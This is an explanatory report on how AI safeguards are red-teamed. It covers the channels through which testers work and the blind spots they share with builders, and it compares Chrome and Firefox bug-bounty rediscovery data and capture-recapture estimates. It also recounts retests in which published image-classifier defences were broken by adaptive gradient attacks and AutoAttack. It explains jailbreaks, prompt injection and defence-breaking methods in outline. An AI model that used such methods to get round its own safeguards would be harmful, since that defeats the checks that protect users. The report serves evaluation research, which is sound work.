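# Blind spots when defenders write their own attacks in AI red teaming

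## Who tests AI safeguards, and how a tester comes to share the builder's blind spots

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The method came to AI from the military and cybersecurity, where it depends on outsider and contrarian thinking, according to Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, use red teaming to test the safeguards meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or obeying a hostile instruction. The company that built a safeguard often also writes, selects or pays for the attacks that test it.

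Suppose a team wants to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make poisons. It collects 2,000 prompts that have fooled chatbots before, trains a filter on half of them and tests the filter on the other half. Ten get through, and the team reports that attacks succeed 1% of the time. That figure applies only to the kinds of prompts the team already had. If every prompt in the collection was a single message in English, the test included no long conversations and no other languages, and the team still doesn't know how often the filter fails on those.

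### Terms

Some safeguards are part of the model, as when a developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, like the invented filter, which is a classifier (a separate model or probe that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or blocked).

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, because someone else hides hostile instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for that user. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests, so an attacker doesn't have to find a new one for each question. The definition in AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* requires that the method work "consistently" over a wide variety of harmful queries. Each test programme decides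 for itself how many queries the method must work on and how complete each answer must be.

Testers usually report an attack success rate. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of red-teaming research, give the classical formula as

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

where D is the set of test queries and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if the model complied with query Qᵢ and 0 if it did not. The rate may be a share of attempts or a share of test scenarios, and the two can lie far apart. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts at one scenario has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The same safeguard then has a success rate of 1% by one count and 87% by the other.

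A static attack comes from a fixed list and stays the same whatever the defence. The tester designs or tunes an adaptive attack for the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, in which the attacker may use any knowledge of that defence. Under this definition, if the developer then changes the defence, the tester needs a new adaptive attack. The distinction matters in practice because Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke published language-model defences when they retested them with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

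A tester's access matters as much as the method. With white-box access, a tester can inspect the model's parameters and internal states and compute how its outputs respond to small changes, while a black-box tester can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, because some testers also receive the model's numerical scores, which can show that a failed attack came close.

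### Four testing channels

Official definitions disagree on whether a developer's test of its own product counts as red teaming. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws, often "in collaboration with developers of AI". CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines it in *AI Red Teaming* as third-party evaluation. In practice, attacks reach developers through four channels: internal teams, hired outsiders, bug bounties and public competitions.

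An internal team is paid by the developer and may own shares in it. It can have white-box access, the safeguard's training data and every earlier version, and it can start work long before outsiders have anything to attack. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, add that legal limits or trade secrets sometimes rule out outside testing. The internal team's deadline is usually the planned release date, and its own company decides what result is good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer could argue that its safeguards suffice, notes that employees with equity may not want to get in the way of a launch. Boredom can also stop any tester from looking for new attacks.

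Hired outsiders include specialist security firms, academic groups and experts in fields such as biology. Government institutes do similar work under other arrangements. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave the US government's CAISI early access to its ChatGPT Agent, and CAISI later red-teamed the released system. The developer decides what outsiders can see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some assessors early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Before the release of GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers worked with successive versions for several months, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The testers'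 instructions define success, and can range from open-ended exploration to a fixed list of domains and a set form for reporting.

Views differ on how to pay these people. OpenAI never makes an outside assessor's payment depend on the result, which guards against buying a favorable verdict. The contractors in the example safety case receive a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the damage they manage to do, and the developer drops those who perform much worse than their peers. The bonus gives them a reason to search hard. A developer that hires testers to find attacks, rather than to give an opinion, has more reason to worry about a half-hearted search than about a biased verdict.

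A bug bounty pays people only if they report a valid flaw. Participants typically test the product as customers get it, for as long as they like while the programme is open. The developer decides in advance what counts as valid. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for instance, accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if the hijack works at least 50% of the time. An injection that works one time in five could still do harm at scale but would not qualify, so the number of valid reports may understate what participants found.

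In a public competition, many people attack the same target for a limited period, usually with black-box access, and the organisers' scoring determines the winners. Prizes attract some entrants, and others take part for enjoyment. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which summarises interviews with dozens of practitioners, lists fun and curiosity among their motives. Singh and colleagues object that such events let the public judge only systems that companies have already built.

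These differences make the channels harder to compare. A red team's members, instructions, tools and number of attack rounds can change what it finds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An outsider may therefore succeed where an insider failed only because the outsider had more time or better pay.

### Three degrees of author overlap

Author overlap is the degree to which the people, data or models that built a safeguard also produced the attacks used to test it. Software testers have long graded independence in a similar way. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic syllabus of an international certification board, lists four levels: the code's author, the author's teammates, testers elsewhere in the organisation, and testers outside it. It favours some distance because author and tester have different cognitive biases.

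The blind spots of an AI safeguard's builders and testers overlap most when the same people build the safeguard and write the attacks. They overlap less when a separate red team inside the same organisation writes the attacks, though the two groups still share managers, planning documents and an interest in the launch. Even a tester with no connection to the builders can share their blind spots if the attacks come from the same data or the same AI model that supplied the safeguard's training examples.

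ISTQB's steps describe only people, so they would miss this last kind, which arises easily. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI took prompts from the red teaming of DALL-E 3, an image generator, had GPT-4 produce many more like them, and built automated tests from the result. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used red-team data in both the safeguards and the tests of those safeguards. Reusing the data saves money, because human testing is expensive and a stored test can be run again on every new model. But once an outsider's discovery is part of the insiders' stock, a new test drawn from that stock is no longer an outside test in any useful sense.

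Outside review does not remove the overlap either. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, recommends in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that third parties either gather evidence about a safeguard or assess evidence the developer has gathered. Assessment may expose a bad method or an overconfident conclusion, but the attacks still come from the developer.

### How overlap could inflate a result

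The builder and the tester may share the same idea of the threat. If a team assumes that an attacker will type a single blunt question, it will design and test its safeguards for that kind of attack, and the tests cannot show that the assumption is wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the red team from the people who develop the safeguards, to reduce "the risk of shared blind spots", by using either a separate internal team or external partners. Separation only partly solves this problem if the developer still tells the testers where to look. Ahmad and colleagues report that internal teams at OpenAI generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, although outside experts can then widen them.

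Test attacks may also come from the same source as the training attacks. The invented team tested its filter on a held-back half of its collection, which can show whether the filter has only memorised its examples but can't reveal gaps in the collection. Suppose there are ten families of attack and the collection covers nine. The filter lets through 1% of attacks from each of those nine families and 60% from the tenth. The team's test will show that 1% of attacks get through, but an attacker who tries each family in turn will soon settle on the tenth and succeed in 60% of attempts from then on.

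One precaution in the example safety case is to keep the harmful test requests, and the process that generates them, away from the people building the safeguard. Public test sets lack this separation. NVIDIA points out that a developer can patch a model against the prompts in a public benchmark, so although a low score reveals a weakness, a perfect score doesn't show that the model is secure.

A team's decision about when to stop testing can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Suppose the team attacks its filter, repairs each hole it finds, and repeats until a round finds nothing. The published account reports that clean round, but the team would have kept going if the round had found a hole. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on test data, which suggests that the team should attack once more after the last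 repair and report the result whatever it is. A real attacker has no release date to meet and may put in far more effort than the developer did. To compensate, Google DeepMind's paper proposes giving red teamers advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. Company politics can also cut the search short. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study based on interviews with practitioners in China, warns that red teaming can become a procedural formality.

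Finally, developers often score the test by their own rule. The term I(Qᵢ) in the formula for attack success depends on a judgement about what counts as compliance. Lin and colleagues note that some researchers look for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I am sorry", and others ask a language model to judge. A search for refusal phrases will count a rambling, useless answer as a successful attack, which makes the safeguard look worse than it is, while a rule that requires a complete and correct answer will count a mostly useful one as a failed attack, which makes the safeguard look better. The reported figure also depends on how developers combine results. If two attacks each succeed on ten of a hundred requests, with no overlap, a developer can report 10% for each attack or 20% for the pair.

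No outside standard settles such choices. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the premise that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) says there is a similar lack of standards for reporting red-teaming results. It warns of "approval-stamping", in which a company cites its red-teaming of a system as an assurance but gives no details of what it found or fixed.

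### What builders know

There are good reasons to let builders attack their own work. They know which shortcuts they took, where they had too few training examples and which component they added in a hurry. ISTQB notes that independence does not replace familiarity, since developers can efficiently find many defects in their own code. An adaptive attack depends on knowledge of the defence, and builders start with the most. An outsider with a week of black-box access may find nothing wrong with a weak safeguard, so that result would be poor evidence of the safeguard's strength.

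*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), however, suggests that people not involved in developing a system may find it easier to adopt an attacker's skills. The two points are compatible, because a builder's knowledge is most useful for testing weaknesses the builder already suspects, and a blind spot is by definition one the builder doesn't suspect. A developer can also give an independent team the full design of the safeguard and let that team decide what to try. Doing so means disclosing trade secrets and sensitive details, which is one reason outsiders so often work with less information.

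### What makes an attack new

Whether outsiders find attacks that insiders missed depends on what counts as a new attack, and "new" has at least three meanings. An attack may be unknown to the developer, even if others know about it. It may use a technique that nobody has described. Or it may apply a known technique where nobody had tried it, such as a disguise already used against chatbots that also works against a new kind of filter.

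Suppose a stranger gets past the poison filter by writing the request in a simple code. Encoding is an old technique, one of the language-based strategies in NVIDIA's summary, but applying it to this filter is new if nobody had tried it before. Either way, an outsider often cannot tell whether the developer already knew of the flaw, because the developer's list of known flaws is usually private.

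The later sections keep these meanings apart because they point to different faults in the developer's testing. If a known technique gets through, the developer could have caught it with a longer checklist, written without outside help. No checklist could have included a technique that did not yet exist. If the developer knew about a flaw and left it open, the fault was the failure to repair it, which better attackers would not have prevented.

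Rediscovery, when two testers working independently find the same flaw, can be used to measure how much testers' searches overlap. If insiders and outsiders keep reporting the same flaws, outsiders add little except more labor. If they rarely do, each group is probably looking in places the other has missed, and there are likely to be flaws that neither has found.

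## Web browsers: how far inside and outside bug finders overlap

Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox web browsers, keep records that can be used to study the overlap between inside and outside bug finders. Both companies employ people to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to manipulate a program or the computer running it. Both also pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Employees and outsiders search the same product, and the records often show who reported a flaw and whether someone else reported it too. AI red teaming mostly lacks such data.

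### What paid outsiders contributed

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of rewards and security advisories for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome reports, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox reports. These reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Mozilla paid a fixed sum for each valid report, while Google typically paid less but offered a few much larger prizes. In both programmes, the typical recipient earned only one reward.

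*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), summarizing the study by Finifter and colleagues, reports that employees found most of the vulnerabilities in both Chrome and Firefox. By 2012, however, outsiders were reporting more of Chrome's critical vulnerabilities than Google's staff. Google rates a flaw critical if an attacker could use it to run any program on a person's computer during ordinary browsing, so outsiders were finding serious flaws as well as any minor bugs that employees had ignored. Severity is a poor way to compare the two companies' testers, though, because Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities than Chrome, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to a difference in how the browsers are built.

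The study also compared bounty hunters with individual employees. According to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, Google paid 371 rewards for flaws in stable releases, the versions that most people use. Its most productive internal researcher found 263 vulnerabilities, about 70% as many, which suggests how much an insider's knowledge of the product can help. Chrome's rewards cost about $485 a day, close to the $500 a day that the researchers assumed for one developer, and they concluded that the rewards were good value. Google and Mozilla had also each hired at least three successful bounty hunters.

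None of these figures shows what the employees would have missed, because an employee might have found the same flaw a month after the outsider did. The outsider's report would still have been useful if an attacker was likely to find the flaw during that month, but it would be evidence of a slow search rather than a blind spot. Rediscovery data come closer to showing what employees would have missed.

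### How often two people report the same flaw

Finifter and colleagues found little rediscovery, although later accounts of their figures differ. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports that two or more parties had independently found 15 of 668 Chrome vulnerabilities, or 2.25%. Herr and colleagues cite a mean rate of 4.6% from the same study. The figures may differ because one is an average of several rates and the other is a share of all the flaws.

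Herr and colleagues then built their own larger dataset. It included only high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, except for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which they also included medium-severity ones. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it, and counted it only once no matter how many duplicate reports it had.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Rediscovered | Rate |
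|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These figures are revised because the first version of the paper contained a serious error. For Chrome, the researchers had trusted the "duplicate" labels in the bug database. Many of these duplicates came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated system for feeding junk data to the browser until it crashes, and others were repeat reports by one person. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted the mistake and gave a provisional Chrome rate of 6% to 9%. For the final version, the team checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and got 10.8%. Firefox's rate fell from 17.1% to 14.0% after a similar check. The revised method is sound enough to use, but the changes to the Chrome figure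 show how much a rediscovery rate depends on the rule for recognising a duplicate.

The rates also combine overlap between insiders and outsiders with overlap between two outsiders. In January 2015 Google found a flaw in Chrome's speech recognition, and less than three weeks later the Zero Day Initiative, an outside programme, reported it too. In February 2011 an independent researcher and a Microsoft employee, both outsiders to Google, reported another Chrome flaw eleven days apart. Both cases count equally towards the 10.8%, so the share of Chrome's flaws that both Google and an outsider found may be smaller.

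Several features of the data lower the rates. Once a company publishes a patch, people have little reason to report the same flaw again, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the patch. Someone connected with OpenSSL told the researchers that this period could be as short as seven days. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Companies may also fix flaws found by their own staff without recording them. Even for the famous Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which two groups found within days of each other in 2014, OpenSSL's records list only one group.

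Other features push the rates up. Some bounty hunters submit the same flaw more than once under different names. CERT/CC has seen finders share a flaw before reporting it so that several people can claim a reward. News of a flaw in one product also draws honest researchers to search that product, and they may use the same tools. Herr and colleagues count a flaw as rediscovered even when ClusterFuzz and an outsider's similar program both find it. That is reasonable for judging the danger from attackers, but less useful for measuring how differently people think.

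Overlap also varies with the severity of the flaw. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that testers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws in its programmes, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity grades. If the same holds elsewhere, testers overlap least on the flaws that do the most damage.

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, got a much lower figure by measuring something different. It took a private group's stock of 207 vulnerabilities and found that, after a year, other people had discovered and made public about 6% of them. Herr and colleagues object that the dataset is small and secret, and that it represents the flaws a government might keep for its own use. RAND's design has an advantage here because it compares one expert group's finds with everyone else's.

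In all of these datasets, most recorded flaws have only one known finder. Testers may look in different places, but browsers may also contain so many flaws, and companies may patch them so fast, that two people rarely have time to find the same one.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many animals live in an area. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015), a column on measuring computer security, explains their method, called capture-recapture, using frogs as an example. You catch some frogs, mark them, put them back in the pond and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, you probably caught about a third of the pond's frogs the first time.

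For software, let n₁ be the number of flaws that the first team finds, n₂ the number that the second team finds, and m the number found by both. The first team has found n₁ of the unknown total N. If the teams search independently, the first team's share of the second team's finds should be about the same as its share of all flaws:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, and therefore N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For small samples, Geer recommends a corrected version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which also gives an estimate when the teams find no bugs in common.

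If a program has 100 flaws and two independent teams find 40 and 30 of them, the second team should find about 30% of the first team's 40 flaws, which is 12. The formula then gives the correct total, 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 58 flaws, so they correctly conclude that 42 remain.

If the teams instead have the same training and the same ideas about where flaws occur, they might still find 40 and 30 flaws but have 20 in common. The estimated total then falls to 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they have found 50 flaws, so they believe that 10 remain, when 50 actually remain. The teams will probably take the large overlap as a sign that they have nearly finished.

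The error grows if both teams overlook the same part of the program. If half of the 100 flaws are there and the teams search the other half independently, they will share about 24 flaws, because 40 × 30 / 50 = 24, and the formula will give a total of 50. That total is right only for the half they searched. They have found 46 flaws and expect to find 4 more, but 54 remain.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the two teams divide the program between them and find only 6 of the same flaws, the formula gives 200. Such a division could explain some of the low rediscovery in browsers, since bounty hunters have good reason to avoid places where they expect employees to have looked already.

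Statisticians have long known about this problem. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, identifies dependence between lists as the point where capture-recapture fails in software inspection. The method also underestimates the total when some items are easier to find than others, as software flaws certainly are. With a third or fourth list, an analyst can model some of the dependence, but the estimate still depends on an assumption that the data cannot test. A developer with separate lists from its employees, hired experts, bounty hunters and a public competition would have the same difficulty, and no calculation on those lists would reveal a flaw that all four groups overlooked.

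Researchers have often tested the method in practice without a known answer to check it against. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on a related counting problem in mathematics, notes that when Eick and co-workers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992, they applied it to 13 review sessions whose true number of defects nobody knew.

Capture-recapture also requires the population to stay the same between the two searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how a company could arrange this by having one team review code for vulnerabilities, leaving them unfixed, and having a second team search the same code. The estimate is no longer useful if programmers keep adding new flaws. Browser makers fix serious flaws as soon as they can, which protects the public but removes those flaws before anyone can find them again. The browser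 logs therefore don't provide a clean count of the flaws found by both searches, which is the m in the formula.

Geer also describes removal-capture, in which the hunters keep the first catch and then hunt again for the same length of time. This is closer to what a developer does when it finds flaws, fixes them and searches again. If the hunters catch the same share of the remaining population each time, the total is n₁² / (n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are now the first and second catches. A team that finds 40 flaws and then 24 would estimate 1,600 / 16 = 100 flaws in total.

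This method has the same weakness. Suppose a team searches only half of the program, where 50 of the 100 flaws are, and finds 80% of the remaining flaws there in each round. It finds 40 flaws, fixes them, and then finds 8 of the 10 left in that half. The formula gives 1,600 / 32 = 50, so the team believes that 2 flaws remain when there are 52. The fall from 40 to 8 shows that the team has nearly run out of its own ideas.

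*Vulnerability Forecasting* mentions another technique, in which a company plants flaws and counts how many its testers find. This can avoid some of these problems because the company knows how many flaws it planted. But the people who plant them can use only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, so the result may overstate how well testers find other kinds.

There may be no useful total to estimate. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) finds little support for the view that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities is small enough to manage, and sees no reason to think it is limited in practice. Spring therefore recommends spending on fast patches and on systems that can withstand attacks. If Spring is right about the number, an estimate of 60 or 100 describes only what a particular group of testers could find with a given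 amount of effort.

### Where the comparison with AI safeguards fails

The calculations for shared blind spots also apply to AI red teams, but jailbreaks are much harder to count than browser flaws. A browser flaw usually has a location in the code, and two reports are duplicates if the same repair fixes both. A jailbreak has no such location, and an attacker can reword it in countless ways. If one team finds 40 successful prompts and another finds 30, with none in common, Geer's corrected formula estimates a total of 1,270 prompts. If an analyst then sorts the same prompts by technique and finds that the first team used 8 techniques and the second used 6, with 4 in common, the simple formula estimates a total of 12 techniques. Both estimates use the same test results, and there is no standard way to decide which prompts to group together.

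Chance also makes shared finds harder to count. A language model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so two teams may try the same attack and only one may succeed. The number of shared finds therefore depends partly on how many times each team repeated its attempts.

Repairs are also less certain for AI models than for browsers, where correcting a faulty line of code can often remove the flaw completely. Training a model to refuse a reported jailbreak, or adding the jailbreak to a filter's training examples, may block that wording but leave the underlying weakness. If an outsider later gets through with a variation, the developer can log it as a new flaw or as a rediscovery of the old one, and that choice changes the measured overlap between the flaws found by outsiders and those found by the internal team.

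## Image classifiers: defences that passed their authors' tests and failed others'

Most of these counting problems don't arise with image classifiers, because a label is either right or wrong and researchers can agree in advance on how far an attacker may alter a picture. In three studies between 2018 and 2020, researchers retested dozens of published defences and found that the figures reported by the defences' own authors were nearly always too high.

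### Adversarial images and robust accuracy

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would see no important difference. In the most common test, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Many of the test pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

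Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. If x is an image, y its correct label, f the classifier and ε the limit, the image counts towards robust accuracy only if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ that alters no colour value by more than ε

Testers can't check every possible change to an image for a large classifier, so they run attacks and count the images it still labels correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that the resulting accuracy is only an upper bound. If a classifier still labels 60% of images correctly after an attack, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

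The usual attack needs white-box access. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker then adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats the process. If the gradient is useless, the attack fails even when adversarial images exist.

### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines that failure. The researchers studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences depended on spoiling the gradient. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

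Some of the seven defences converted the image into a form for which no gradient exists. The researchers got round this by using a smooth approximation of the conversion when they computed the gradient. Other defences altered the image at random, so a gradient computed for one alteration was little help with the next. For these, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

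Two author teams had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. One team's defence resized and padded each image at random, and the team wrote that an attack covering many more of the random patterns would be "computationally impossible". The retest used an attack close to that and cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The other team reported 46% accuracy and thought it too hard to compute gradients through its whole defence. The retest used an approximate gradient and cut accuracy to 9%. Both teams had thought of the attack but misjudged what an attacker could manage, so neither had a blind spot in the strict sense.

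A third team reported 80% robust accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against images made to fool a different model. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the team's own results were a sign that its white-box attack was weak. Robust accuracy fell to 30% in the retest.

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial images until it labels them correctly. The stronger of the two labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. Its authors had run all the checks for spoiled gradients that the retesters recommend, so a team can test its own work soundly.

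### Thirteen defences, most of them already attacked by their authors

Researchers took the advice to attack their own defences. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and broke every one. According to their case notes, three of the papers had no adaptive attack, so at most ten teams had tried one. Twelve teams replied and confirmed the results.

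The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the defences.

| Defence | Authors' test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, classifier with detectors | 30% | 11% |

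Some defences kept part of their robustness, but that robustness didn't always come from the new idea. The model that mixup inference was added to scored 42.5% without the defence, so the defence had added almost nothing.

The authors made several kinds of mistake. Some reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it enough. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Its authors used a technique from the 2018 retests to get past the reconstruction, but did not average the gradient over different random deletions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged it over 40 deletions, which lowered robust accuracy from 50% to 32%.

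Other teams stopped their attacks too early. The ensemble-diversity team, which combined several classifiers trained to differ from one another, listed many attacks, but three of them were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack lowered it to zero.

The team that used error-correcting codes misread a sign that its test was faulty. It reported almost 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change every colour value by half of its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier should do better than chance, which is 10% for ten classes. Unnecessary calculations in the team's code had made the gradients unreliable, but the team took the fall in accuracy at larger limits as evidence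 of robustness. Once Tramèr and colleagues had removed those calculations, a few standard improvements to the attack were enough to break the defence.

The hardest mistake to spot was in the test of asymmetrical adversarial training, a defence that adds a detector for each class and accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class accepts it. The defenders wrote an attack specially for it, and the retesters at first expected the defence to survive. But the defenders' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, although an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the classifier has chosen. This wasted much of the small change that the attacker was allowed to make to the image. When the retesters aimed at one wrong class at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

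None of the thirteen breaks needed a new technique. A checklist could have caught the runs that were too short and the impossible result on grey pictures. It would probably not have caught the badly chosen goal, because the authors had followed the usual advice and written an attack for their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers contributed to the problem, since they typically presented only the final, successful attack and not how the attackers had found it. They also warn against using their own attacks as templates, because someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop a given attack.

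The retesters picked the thirteen defences for variety, so the fact that they broke all thirteen can't be used to estimate how many defences fail. The retesters were also leading specialists, and Nicholas Carlini worked on both this study and the 2018 one. The results show that very skilled outsiders with the authors' code could find what the authors had missed, but less experienced outsiders might have made the same mistakes.

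### One attack for every defence

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to make test results depend less on the tester's skill. They combined four existing or improved attacks into one package, AutoAttack, and fixed all the settings, so the tester no longer chooses the step size, the number of steps or the attack's goal. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth is a black-box random search. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

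They ran it on 49 models without random components, most of them with the original authors' own files:

| Change from the reported robust accuracy | Models |
|---|---|
| Fell by more than 30 points | 8 |
| Fell by 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Fell by less than 10 points | 35 |
| Did not fall | 1 |

The best-known version of adversarial training, by Madry and colleagues, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. A defence by Pang and colleagues fell from 31.4% to zero, and one by Taghanaki and colleagues, tested on handwritten digits, fell from 64.25% to zero. Croce and Hein also tested nine versions of defences that use randomness. All nine scored below their reported figures, seven by more than 10 points.

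The variety of AutoAttack's attacks explains these drops better than extra computing power does, because its computing budget was similar to the average in the original papers. Against the Pang defence, one of the four attacks left accuracy at 89% and another reduced it to zero, so a team that happened to use only the first would have seen an excellent result. In the one case where the figure did not fall, the authors had tested their model with an attack that needed much more computation than AutoAttack, and the two results differed by 0.03 points.

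Most of the drops were under 10 points, so defenders' own tests usually overstated robustness modestly, and occasionally showed robustness that did not exist. Readers could not have told from the original papers which defences were modestly overstated and which had no robustness.

### What happened to the standard

Croce, Hein and others made AutoAttack the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The organisers run the test themselves rather than accept the authors' figures. To keep the test reliable, they exclude defences that remove the gradient, use randomness or run an optimisation process while classifying, all of which had caused trouble in the earlier retests. AutoAttack also issues a warning if its black-box attack finds noticeably more failures than its gradient attacks. That happened with a k-Winners Take All model. Its authors had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack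 gave 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues got 7.4% by repeating the black-box search more times.

AutoAttack remained the usual test in 2026, according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). But because it is public, developers can fit their defences to it, even without meaning to. The leaderboard includes three models that developers made by adding a component to an existing robust model. Testers later attacked these models in ways suited to the added component.

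| Addition | Original model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition appeared to improve the original model on the fixed test, but made it do worse under the adapted attack. The errors are far smaller than the 30-point drops of 2020, but large enough to change the ranking, in which MeanSparse would otherwise be first.

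*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a more serious gap. Some newer defences give the classifier extra "dummy" classes. AutoAttack counts pushing an image into a dummy class as success, although this does the defender no harm, so it overstates the defence's robustness.

Defenders have also regained some discretion over how they test, because the full test takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of the four attacks, used a quarter of the test images and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. The paper disclosed these changes, applied the same settings to every model it compared, and estimated that its scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

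Tramèr and colleagues had predicted that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand for each defence. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of the four defences that both groups tested, and it could not be applied directly to many of the others. AI agents might eventually design these attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published image defences, working from the original research code. The best agent broke 21% of them, though AI agents have become far more capable since then.

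### Why language models have no AutoAttack

AutoAttack works because researchers agree on how much an attacker may change, a computer can recognise a wrong label, and a search that needs little compute finds most of the failures. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that none of these conditions holds for language models.

An attacker can type anything into a chatbot, so chatbot attacks have no equivalent of the limit of 8 steps per colour value used for images. Counting every input that produces harmful text as a successful attack doesn't work, because a user could paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which would reveal no weakness.

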